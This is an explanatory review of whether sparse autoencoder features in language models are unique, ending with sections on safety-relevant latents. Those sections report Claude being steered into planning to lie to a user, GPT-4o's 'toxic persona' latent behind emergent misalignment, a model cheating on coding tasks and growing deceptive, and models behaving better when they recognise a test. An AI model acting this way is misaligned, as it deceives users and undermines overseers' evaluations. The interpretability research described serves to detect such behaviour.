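Nelson and colleagues had to strengthen their assumption about coefficients after the conference accepted their paper. They found a gap in the proof while translating it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The original assumption required k varied codes that share a combination of latents in one SAE, but the proof needs codes that also share a combination in the other SAE. Hillar and Sommer solve the same problem by requiring many samples from each combination.

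### Tests of more identifiable autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE, one after another. AbsTopK allows negative coefficients and keeps the k largest in absolute value, so one latent can replace an opposing pair. iSAE adds the penalty on overlapping atoms. iSAE-ME replaces the single-pass encoder with one that refines its code in five steps.

They trained several SAEs of each design with different seeds, each with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per input. The synthetic activations in the table combine 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

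| Data | SAE design | Reconstruction error | Similarity of paired atoms | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
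| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the runs of iSAE-ME agreed almost perfectly. With AbsTopK and iSAE, the atoms matched well but the active latents overlapped by less than half, so similar dictionaries don't guarantee that the same latents are active. The synthetic coefficients could be negative, which put the ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage. Clustering the true directions made the task harder, and the overlap for iSAE-ME fell to 0.873.

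On Pythia-160M, iSAE-ME reconstructed the activations best, but its latents agreed least across seeds. Its overlap of 0.375 means two runs shared roughly 22 of their 40 active latents on a typical input, compared with about 31 for AbsTopK. On the image model DINOv2, iSAE had the highest overlap, at 0.585, and iSAE-ME again had the lowest, at 0.356. On either model, no design improved on TopK in both reconstruction and agreement.

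The theorem doesn't conflict with these results, because it guarantees close agreement only when the reconstruction error is near zero. Even the best SAE on Pythia missed about 15 percent of the activations' squared length. Nelson and colleagues mainly suspect that training fails to reach the best solution, but they also consider it possible that 4,096 latents are too few.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to separate the dictionary's effect from the encoder's by recomputing the codes for each learned dictionary with orthogonal matching pursuit. On Pythia, penalizing overlap between atoms raised the agreement of these codes from 0.398 to 0.472 but lowered the agreement of the SAE's own codes. They call matching pursuit an "oracle", but it can choose the wrong atoms, so disagreements between its codes don't prove that several codes are equally good.

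### The case for atomic features

The classical theorems assume that a true dictionary exists. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that this assumption leads to testable predictions, and that results from SAEs trained on two models largely confirm them.

They assume that every activation is an exact combination of at most K atoms from a dictionary of M atoms, with positive coefficients. They also assume that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the RIP and that every combination of K atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Under these assumptions, they prove that

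- no other dictionary of M atoms can describe every activation with K atoms at a time;
- no dictionary of any size can do so with fewer than K at a time;
- a dictionary with fewer than M atoms would need at least 2K at a time for some activations.

Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, whereas this theorem also covers dictionaries that differ in either. But the assumption about combinations of features is hard to satisfy, because some features never occur together in text and others always do.

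Their "recovery principle" drops the requirement of exact reconstruction. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active. Suppose that an SAE has m latents, fewer than the true number of atoms, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all but the m most common atoms. If the SAE's loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it approximately recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

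where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Larger SAEs leave a smaller tail, so they should recover more of the commonest atoms while keeping those that smaller SAEs had already found. This version requires that any atom sometimes occur without any other given atom and that the SAE use the right number of active latents. It assumes that training comes close to the optimum, and doesn't explain how.

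The guaranteed number of atoms can be small. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of m. Giving an SAE 32 times as many latents would then increase the guaranteed number less than sixfold. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations than the bound guarantees, and they think the bound could be improved.

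They tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models, which convert a whole text into a vector for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on up to 90 million texts. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent of the directions for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. Common features were more likely to persist.

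This is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs agree less across seeds. The persistent Gemini directions, about 3,000 in all, are only 2 percent of the latents in the largest SAE, so two SAEs of that size could share all of them and still differ in most of the others. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes, which probably also started from different weights, but not SAEs that differed only in their seed.

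Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different mixtures of texts. Between 26 and 59 percent of the directions had a match in the SAE trained on another mixture. For PCA, the figure was usually about 1 percent and at most 15 percent. They take the low PCA figures as evidence that similarity between the datasets does not fully explain the SAE matches. However, PCA is a weak comparison because its axes can rotate between almost identical datasets when some variances are nearly equal.

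The largest SAEs on the two embedding models shared 11,000 features, about 8 percent of their latents, where a match required an activation correlation of at least 0.7. These included features for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. The shared features are harder to attribute to one model's coordinates, but both SAEs were trained on the same texts, which may favour similar categories.

### Feature splitting and absorption

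A latent in a small SAE often has several narrower counterparts in a larger one. This is called feature splitting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use such patterns to argue against the idea that a large enough SAE finds the true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

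The test for completeness was to add latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones, one at a time. If an added latent reduced the reconstruction error, it captured information that the smaller SAE had missed. Such latents usually had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size, including one that responded to "make sure". This shows that small SAEs are incomplete, as Peng and colleagues also predict.

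The two groups disagree about whether latents in large SAEs can be broken down further. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. It approximated each atom with about four of its own 2,304 latents. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with "E". Given explanations of the meta-latents that make up a randomly chosen SAE latent, GPT-4o-mini identified that latent from five options 73 percent of the time.

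The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the atoms, so the decompositions left out nearly half of it. The Einstein latent might combine several shared features with one specific to Einstein. It would then still be a mixture, but not one made entirely of broader concepts.

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why training might favour mixtures. Six latents, for three colours and three shapes, can describe a blue square with two active latents. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, which rules out a shorter description, doesn't apply here because an object never has two colours at once and the example ignores variation in strength. If blue and square are perpendicular directions with strengths 1 and 0.5, the best multiple of a "blue square" latent at 45 degrees to both misses 10 percent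 of the activation's squared length, while separate latents reconstruct it exactly.

A category and its members cause a related problem. Let p be the direction for "animal" and c the direction for "dog", with strengths a and b. "Dog" is active only when "animal" is, and for any number λ,

ap + bc = (a + λb)p + b(c − λp).

The data therefore can't determine the direction for "dog", since c − λp fits them as well as c does. If λ is positive, both latents activate on the same inputs as before. If λ is −1, the atom for "dog" becomes c + p and the coefficient of "animal" becomes a − b. If a = b, the "animal" latent doesn't activate on dogs, which is the absorption described earlier.

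Peng and colleagues exclude this outcome by assuming that the strength of "dog" can exceed that of "animal", which would sometimes make a − b negative. Under this assumption, they prove that large enough SAEs recover which inputs activate the category and its members, though not the exact directions of these features. They don't show that the assumption holds for every category in real models.

Their theory makes the unusual prediction that, as SAEs grow, a broad feature may split into narrower ones and later reappear as a feature of its own. They found examples in the Gemini model among latents for the first letters of words. The table shows the share of inputs with each prefix that activated the latent.

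| Latents in SAE | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | General "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | General "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | General "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle-sized SAE, the "ab" latent's direction combines the largest SAE's direction for "ab" with a smaller amount of its direction for "a". Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. They use latents from the largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, but they can't show that those latents are indivisible, since an even larger SAE might split them.

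The dip in the broad feature disappeared when smaller SAEs were allowed 128 active latents, as many as the largest, instead of 32 or 64. Most of the splitting may come from allowing too few active latents. This could also explain the mixtures that Leask and colleagues found. Their GPT-2 SAEs grew from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, but the average number active stayed between 42 and 44. Training GPT-2 SAEs with more active latents and repeating the meta-SAE analysis would test this. Until then, it is hard to say which result is more typical, because the models and sparsity differ.

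### Curved concepts

Both sides of that dispute look for individual directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts instead occupy curved, low-dimensional shapes, which they call manifolds. They found such shapes for days of the week, colours, temperatures and ages in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. When they gradually moved activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly, so the model seems to use the shape.

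Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle, with activations (cos θ, sin θ). If coefficients can be negative, any two perpendicular axes in the plane describe the circle equally well, so the data determine the plane but not its axes. The classical theorems don't identify a unique pair either, because both coordinates are nearly always nonzero.

An SAE can also place separate latents along different parts of the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. If each day has its own latent, each input needs only one active latent, whereas two axes usually need two. Days form seven natural groups, but for a continuous concept such as temperature, the curve's shape doesn't determine where one latent should stop responding and the next should start, so different runs could divide the curve differently.

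Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama and selected the latents that best reconstructed each shape. Reconstructing a shape took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. The latents formed a redundant mixture, which they call dilution, rather than a compact set of axes or a clean tiling. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, activating every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

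They suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds disagree because several bases or tilings are valid. Their experiments on Llama didn't test this directly, since they compared designs, sizes and sparsity levels rather than seeds. The explanation fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents from different runs occupy similar subspaces, but that finding doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from curved concepts.

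If this is right, comparing atoms one by one will overstate the disagreement. Bhalla and colleagues therefore tried to group latents by when they activate. Their statistical model, borrowed from physics, estimates a coupling between each pair of latents after accounting for how often each is active and for the influence of the others. Positive couplings suggest latents that work together as axes, and negative ones suggest latents that each cover a different part of a curve. On nine latents for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings clearly separated the three concepts, but cosines between the atoms did not. They warn that grouping is still unreliable because many latents respond to more than one concept.

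Peng and colleagues reply that atomic features can produce curved shapes too. If texts about late Monday activate both "Monday" and "Tuesday", and other neighbouring days overlap in the same way, the activations form a closed loop even when all seven directions are perpendicular. They found that small sets of latents reproduced the shapes for dates and colours in embedding models.

Counting dimensions could help distinguish the two explanations, because a circle lies in a plane, while a loop built from seven perpendicular directions extends into more dimensions. But if neighbouring days overlap heavily, most of the loop's variance can also lie in a plane, so the test would work only if the variance in the remaining dimensions clearly exceeded the noise.

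## Does making runs agree make the features correct?

Making runs agree does not make their features correct, because the rule that makes them agree can lead them all to the same wrong answer. Researchers have made SAEs more repeatable by ordering the latents, building atoms from data points, or pooling latents that recur across seeds. Others skip extraction and read the network's own neurons, which are the same for everyone who analyses the network, but it is less clear what each one means.

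### Putting the latents in order

PCA's components are unique partly because they have an order, and Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to SAEs. Their ordered SAE computes a code z with at most m active latents. It then has to reconstruct the activation from the first latent alone, from the first two, and so on. Training minimises the average of

Σ p_ℓ ‖x − DΛ_ℓz‖²,

where Λ_ℓ sets every entry of the code after the ℓ-th to zero, and p_ℓ is the weight on that prefix. Matryoshka SAEs use only a few prefixes, often 5 to 10, so latents that enter at the same step can still trade places.

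Wang and colleagues offer a proof that if the true dictionary meets the spark condition and all coefficients are positive, the loss is lowest only for the true atoms, in order of frequency. A small example shows that this isn't true in general. Suppose 60 percent of activations equal one atom and 40 percent equal another, 40 degrees away. Each code may use one latent, and the two prefixes have equal weight. With the true atoms, the squared error is 0.4 for the first latent alone and 0 for both, which averages 0.2. If the SAE instead uses one blended atom for every input, the error is about 0.11 at both prefixes, so the blend has the lower loss, much as it did in matching pursuit. The proof doesn't account for the fact that when the second latent is used for an input, the first no longer reconstructs it.

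The method can still work well in practice. Wang and colleagues generated 80-dimensional activations from 100 known atoms. Each activation used five atoms, and some atoms were much more common than others. They trained ten SAEs of each design.

| SAE design | Similarity between runs | Similarity to true atoms | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.0339 |
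| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.0309 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.0073 |

In this test, the latents were also frozen one by one during training, from first to last, which Wang and colleagues found helpful. This brings back a property of deflation, because later latents have to adapt to any errors in the frozen ones.

The gains were more mixed on the language model Gemma-2-2B. This experiment used nine SAEs per design, each with 4,096 latents and no freezing. The positions of matching latents in two ordered SAEs had a correlation of almost 0.8. The early latents of ordered SAEs agreed more than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but their later latents and the dictionary as a whole agreed less. On the smaller Pythia-70M, the advantage over random prefixes ended after about 128 latents. Ordered SAEs also reconstructed Gemma's activations slightly worse. They take more computation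 to train and are sensitive to the choice of weights p_ℓ.

### Building atoms from data points

An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere, even far from all the activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each atom to be a weighted average of activations:

D = WA.

Here each row of A is an activation and each row of D is an atom. The weights in W are nonnegative and each row sums to 1, so each atom is a weighted average of activations. A relaxed version lets atoms move slightly outside the region these averages can reach. Both versions work with existing designs such as TopK.

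Fel and colleagues trained four TopK SAEs on the image model DINOv2, changing only the seed, and found an average similarity of about 0.5 between matched atoms. In one comparison, the second most important latent for recognising rabbits had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with its match in the other run. Older dictionary methods are more stable than ordinary SAEs but reconstruct less accurately. Archetypal SAEs agreed across runs about as well as those older methods, and the relaxed version also reconstructed as well as ordinary SAEs.

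These results come from image models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction, so the method may not transfer easily to language models.

The constraint can also rule out the correct features. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" adds (0, 1). The activations are (0, 0) for texts without animals, (1, 0) for other animals and (1, 1) for dogs. No weighted average of these points has a second coordinate larger than its first, so every atom is at least 45 degrees from (0, 1). An SAE with positive coefficients can reconstruct the dog activations exactly only if it has an atom along (1, 1), which mixes "animal" into "dog". Every run would then show the same absorption. Subtracting the mean activation first would avoid this, because the weighted averages would then lie on all sides of the origin.

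### Pooling latents that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues leave the training of each SAE alone and combine the results of several runs. They

1. go through the latents of all the SAEs, keeping a latent only if its cosine with every latent already kept is below 0.7;
2. count how often each kept latent recurs across the runs;
3. start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that recur most often;
4. train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens instead of the usual billion.

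The new SAE had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. On a standard benchmark, its score for classifying texts with a single latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and its explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Its scores on two tests that involve deleting latents fell from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

The main drawback of pooling is the computation needed to train several SAEs first. Other ways of reducing instability have bigger drawbacks. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried changing the loss so that errors counted for more in directions where activations vary little. This could make the latents more stable, but it made reconstruction much worse.

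The first step of pooling is greedy, so its result can depend on which SAE the procedure reads first. For example, three atoms in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees have a cosine of 0.77 between neighbours and 0.17 between the outer two. If the atom at 0 degrees comes first, the procedure keeps it and the one at 80 but drops the one at 40, leaving two atoms in the pool. If the atom at 40 degrees comes first, the procedure drops both of the others, leaving one.

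Latents selected because they recur are guaranteed a good recurrence score, so that score is not separate evidence that they are correct. Better evidence comes from the latents that recurred least. After equally short training, an SAE initialized with those latents reconstructed worse than one initialized with random weights. Recurring latents are therefore more useful for reconstruction, but this doesn't show that each one matches something the network uses. Pooling also tends to drop a real feature if only a few runs find it.

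### When every run makes the same mistake

PCA is the clearest case of agreement without correctness. Suppose a network represents two independent features, each with variance 1, along u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The covariance matrix is uuᵀ + vvᵀ, and its eigenvectors point along u + v and u − v, with eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4. Each component is a mixture of both features. The eigenvalues are far apart, so every run on the same data returns the same two directions. The similarity between runs is 1, but the similarity to the true directions averages only 0.67. Collecting more data from the same source would only make the wrong answer more precise. (PCA is repeatable only in this narrow sense, since Peng and colleagues found that few of its directions survive a change in the mixture of texts.)

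SAEs can share mistakes too. If two runs made unrelated errors, we would expect them to resemble each other no more than they resemble the true atoms. In the synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, the TopK SAEs were more similar to one another (0.572) than to the true atoms (0.479), so some of their errors must have been the same. Pooling such runs would preserve the shared errors. The ordered SAEs were more similar to the true atoms (0.814) than to one another (0.664), so combining several of them might give a more accurate result.

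Agreement would also have been a poor guide to choosing a design in that test. The TopK SAEs agreed with one another more than either kind of Matryoshka SAE did, but were no closer to the true atoms.

Runs that share a starting point can agree for reasons that have little to do with the data. Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on two different text collections from the same random start. The latents came out in almost exactly the same order, and matched atoms had an average similarity of 0.8. The researchers suspect that training hardly changed the later latents, which appear in few of the prefixes. If so, the SAEs agreed largely because they still had the same random weights.

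Disagreement between runs can also mislead. In the synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the runs roughly agreed on a plane but not on the 20 features in it. The researchers then took examples in which only one unstable latent was active and clustered what the rest of the SAE had left unexplained. The clusters partly recovered the true directions, so the data contained information about the individual features that ordinary training did not use.

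### What tests with known atoms can show

Measuring agreement and correctness separately requires a test with known atoms, like the one by Wang and colleagues. Such a test can show that a method recovers a certain kind of dictionary, but not that a real network has that kind of dictionary. A method can also do well because the test fits its assumptions. In Wang and colleagues' test, the atoms differed widely in frequency, which gave the ordered SAE a clear order to find.

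A second synthetic test, with 32 atoms in 16 dimensions and three active at a time, gave a less impressive result. When the atoms were about equally common, the ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs all had a similarity of about 0.9 to the true atoms. The ordered SAE also reconstructed worse than the TopK SAE, although it had reconstructed best in the first test. Similarly, the design by Nelson and colleagues that agreed almost perfectly on synthetic data agreed least on a real language model.

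Knowing the true features also allows better measures of error. Ordinary reconstruction error reflects rare features very little, because they contribute to few activations. Wang and colleagues measured how well an SAE reconstructed each true feature's contribution and weighted all features equally. This score tracked the quality of the dictionary much better than ordinary error did. But computing it requires the true features, which nobody has for a real network.

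Fel and colleagues use two partial proxies for correctness. One tests whether a dictionary contains the directions that an image model uses to classify objects, and the other tests whether it separates the parts of artificially mixed images. The first is closer to what a real network computes, but it covers only features that correspond to the classifier's labels. The relaxed archetypal SAEs did well on both, which is better evidence of correct features than their stability alone.

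### Reading neurons instead

The alternative is to study the neurons in a language model's feedforward layers (also called MLPs) instead of extracting new directions. Each neuron computes one number for each token, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. The network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, so if we mixed the neurons together with a rotation before that step, the next layer's weights could not in general undo the change. Neurons are therefore less arbitrary than the coordinates of the residual stream. Two people who study the same network start with the same neurons, without choosing a seed, a dictionary size or an order of extraction.

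Researchers largely abandoned neurons as units of analysis because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata retrained Inception v1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99 to 100 percent. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 percent of these had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs,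 and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that expand during training to detect related patterns. One neuron detected "iy" at first, then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges how much the percentages depend on judgement, for instance on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one job and how many weak activations to include.

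The essay also drew sharp criticism (Newsroom America, 2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents. The later *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token through only some of its feedforward blocks, and zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in those blocks raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more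 than the rest.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because the comparison text is random. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, token by token. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

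Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output vector also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

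### What a fixed basis leaves open

Using neurons avoids dependence on the SAE's seed, but the results still depend on the network's seed. If a developer trained the same model again from different random weights, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 would probably do something else. Having a fixed set of units also doesn't show that they are meaningful, because neurons in a network with random weights are just as repeatable as those in a trained one. Neurons therefore have to be justified by what they predict and cause.

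Some of the ambiguity moves from the units to their descriptions. The automated description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John, because it covers only the inputs that activate the neuron. Earlier work that Shone and Dunlap cite found that a neuron's description can change with the dataset. Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1 percent covers only unrelated concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment, so a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different inputs.

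Many concepts also involve more than one neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A researcher then has to decide which neurons belong to the group. Repeatedly finding and removing the most influential neuron would be another greedy procedure, and its result could depend on the first choice. Attention layers also write to the residual stream, so a direction for truth found in the stream may not correspond to any set of neurons.

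Practical tests support a limited role for single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This may be because a classifier can combine evidence from many neurons.

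The number of neurons someone must read to explain a prediction may grow quickly with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent, the increase that Tigges and colleagues had found. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear description, someone explaining a single prediction would have about twenty times as many descriptions to combine for the largest model as for the smallest.

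## What can we conclude when a safety-relevant feature is found, or not found?

Finding a latent for deception shows, at best, that one analysis of a network produced something that detects or changes deceptive behaviour, not that the network itself has a distinct deception feature. Failing to find such a latent shows even less, because the method can miss a feature in many runs if it rarely picks that feature out, and in every run if it can't represent it.

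### Five different claims

When people write that a model has or lacks a deception feature, they may be making any of five claims. Each claim needs different evidence, and non-identifiability weakens some more than others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | If several answers fit the data equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Activations contain information about deception | A probe that works on new examples where deception doesn't coincide with topic, wording or the expected answer | Survives, because any accurate probe will do |
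| One run found a matching latent | Its activations on deceptive and honest texts that played no part in choosing it | Survives as a statement about that run |
| The latent or its subspace recurs | Runs with other seeds, extraction orders and methods, compared with chance | Often survives only for the subspace |
| Changing it changes behaviour as predicted | Edits of several strengths, with random directions as controls | Survives for the effect, but other directions may have the same effect |
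| The network has no such feature | A search that would very probably have found one | Usually fails, because an equally good dictionary may contain one |

For claims about decoding, the labels are a bigger problem than the choice among equivalent probes. A probe might detect text about lying instead of lying by the model. It might also detect the answer a game's rules prescribe instead of the truth, as Jayabahu's probes did.

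A latent that seems to match a concept needs testing on fresh examples, because an SAE has so many latents that some will match by chance. Suppose a researcher has ten deceptive texts, ten honest ones and an SAE with 2.1 million latents. A latent that ranks the texts at random has a 1 in 184,756 chance of putting every deceptive text above every honest one, so we should expect about 11 such latents by chance. With 20 texts of each kind, we would almost never see even one by chance. Testing on fresh examples doesn't rule out every problem, though, because even the partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* scored well on standard benchmarks.

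Anyone claiming that a subspace recurs has to report its dimension, because larger subspaces overlap more by chance. In a 768-dimensional space, a random 10-dimensional subspace captures on average only 1.3 percent of a direction's squared length, so close agreement between two small subspaces is strong evidence of recurrence. Agreement between two subspaces of several hundred dimensions is much weaker evidence.

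An edit can also have the same effect in every run even when the individual latents don't recur. Researchers trained ten autoencoders with different random weights and data orders (*SALVE*, 2025), and each learned a different set of latents. When the researchers used these autoencoders to suppress particular classes in a classifier, the effect grew with the strength of the edit in nearly the same way each time, and the same classes were always the hardest to suppress. This suggests that the pattern came mainly from the classifier and not from one autoencoder's latents.

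A latent might recur in every run without influencing the behaviour it seems to describe. Quite different steering vectors can have similar effects, so a successful edit doesn't show which direction the network itself uses.

### Deception-related latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, including one with about 1 million latents and one with about 34 million. They found latents related to security flaws in code, flattery, secrecy, manipulation and treacherous turns (betrayal after apparent cooperation).

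Researchers tested some of these latents by clamping, which means holding a latent's coefficient at a chosen value while the model runs. When they clamped the secrecy latent to five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote out a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

In another test, researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude normally says it has, which is untrue because its design doesn't allow this kind of forgetting. Clamping a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. Clamping a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer. The experiment is therefore evidence that clamping either latent changes Claude's behaviour, but it doesn't single out either one as the latent that controls honesty.

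These latents also respond to deception as a subject, whoever is deceiving. The latent labelled "treacherous turns" is active on a passage about a bait-and-switch by a company making an acquisition. Anthropic's researchers expected such latents in any model trained on many stories about betrayal, and warned that their existence alone shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They thought it more informative to study when the latents activate, for example whether they do so when someone asks the model about its own goals.

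For a few latents, they also tried subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, using the same examples that had led them to the latent. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions, and steering with them mostly didn't have the expected effect. This doesn't count strongly against the latents, since a difference computed from one or a few examples includes a lot that is unrelated to the concept, but it doesn't confirm them either. Each latent came from a single SAE, so the clamping experiments don't show how likely another seed would be to produce it.

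### The "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment occurs when developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, and it then behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They

1. trained one SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the base model;
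2. measured how much each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning on bad data;
3. steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents they had shortlisted on this basis;
4. kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at most 10 percent of the answers incoherent.

The strongest was latent 10, which they call the toxic persona. It is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations made their answers less misaligned.

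The latent also worked as a detector. Its change in activation perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones, although nine misaligned models had been used to select it. A better test used mixtures of good and bad data. The latent's activation rose substantially when only 5 percent of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when 25 percent of the data was bad for health advice, and 75 percent for code. The latent also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

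The OpenAI researchers varied the fine-tuning data and trained some of the models with three seeds. They also ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, and the toxic persona latent (latent 10) was still among the top 100. Repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds tests whether the misalignment recurs, but every result relied on the same SAE, so the experiments don't show whether latent 10 would reappear if the SAE were retrained.

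*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to four models with public weights and found that bad fine-tuning data strengthened latents related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with individual latents raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent in aligned models and reduced it almost to normal in misaligned ones. This is good evidence that the same kind of feature occurs in different models, which matters more for safety than whether one particular latent recurs. It doesn't show how often a second SAE trained on GPT-4o would contain latent 10.

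A second SAE might also divide the same concepts among its latents differently. Six of the ten latents in GPT-4o related to sarcasm, and their atoms resembled one another much more than random atoms would. The latents still differed in the misbehaviour they produced. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents did cause factual errors. Another SAE might have one broad sarcasm latent instead of several, and a monitor built on latent 31 would then have no exact counterpart in that SAE.

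Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy audit. They already knew which behaviour to look for, had prompts that elicited it, and could detect it with an automatic grader. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the relevant change was probably among the most prominent inside the model. Researchers looking for an unknown form of deception might have none of these advantages.

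### Evaluation awareness in Anthropic's system cards

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. Such a model might behave better in safety tests than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with that model in 2025, describes an attempt to measure this effect by examining the model's internals.

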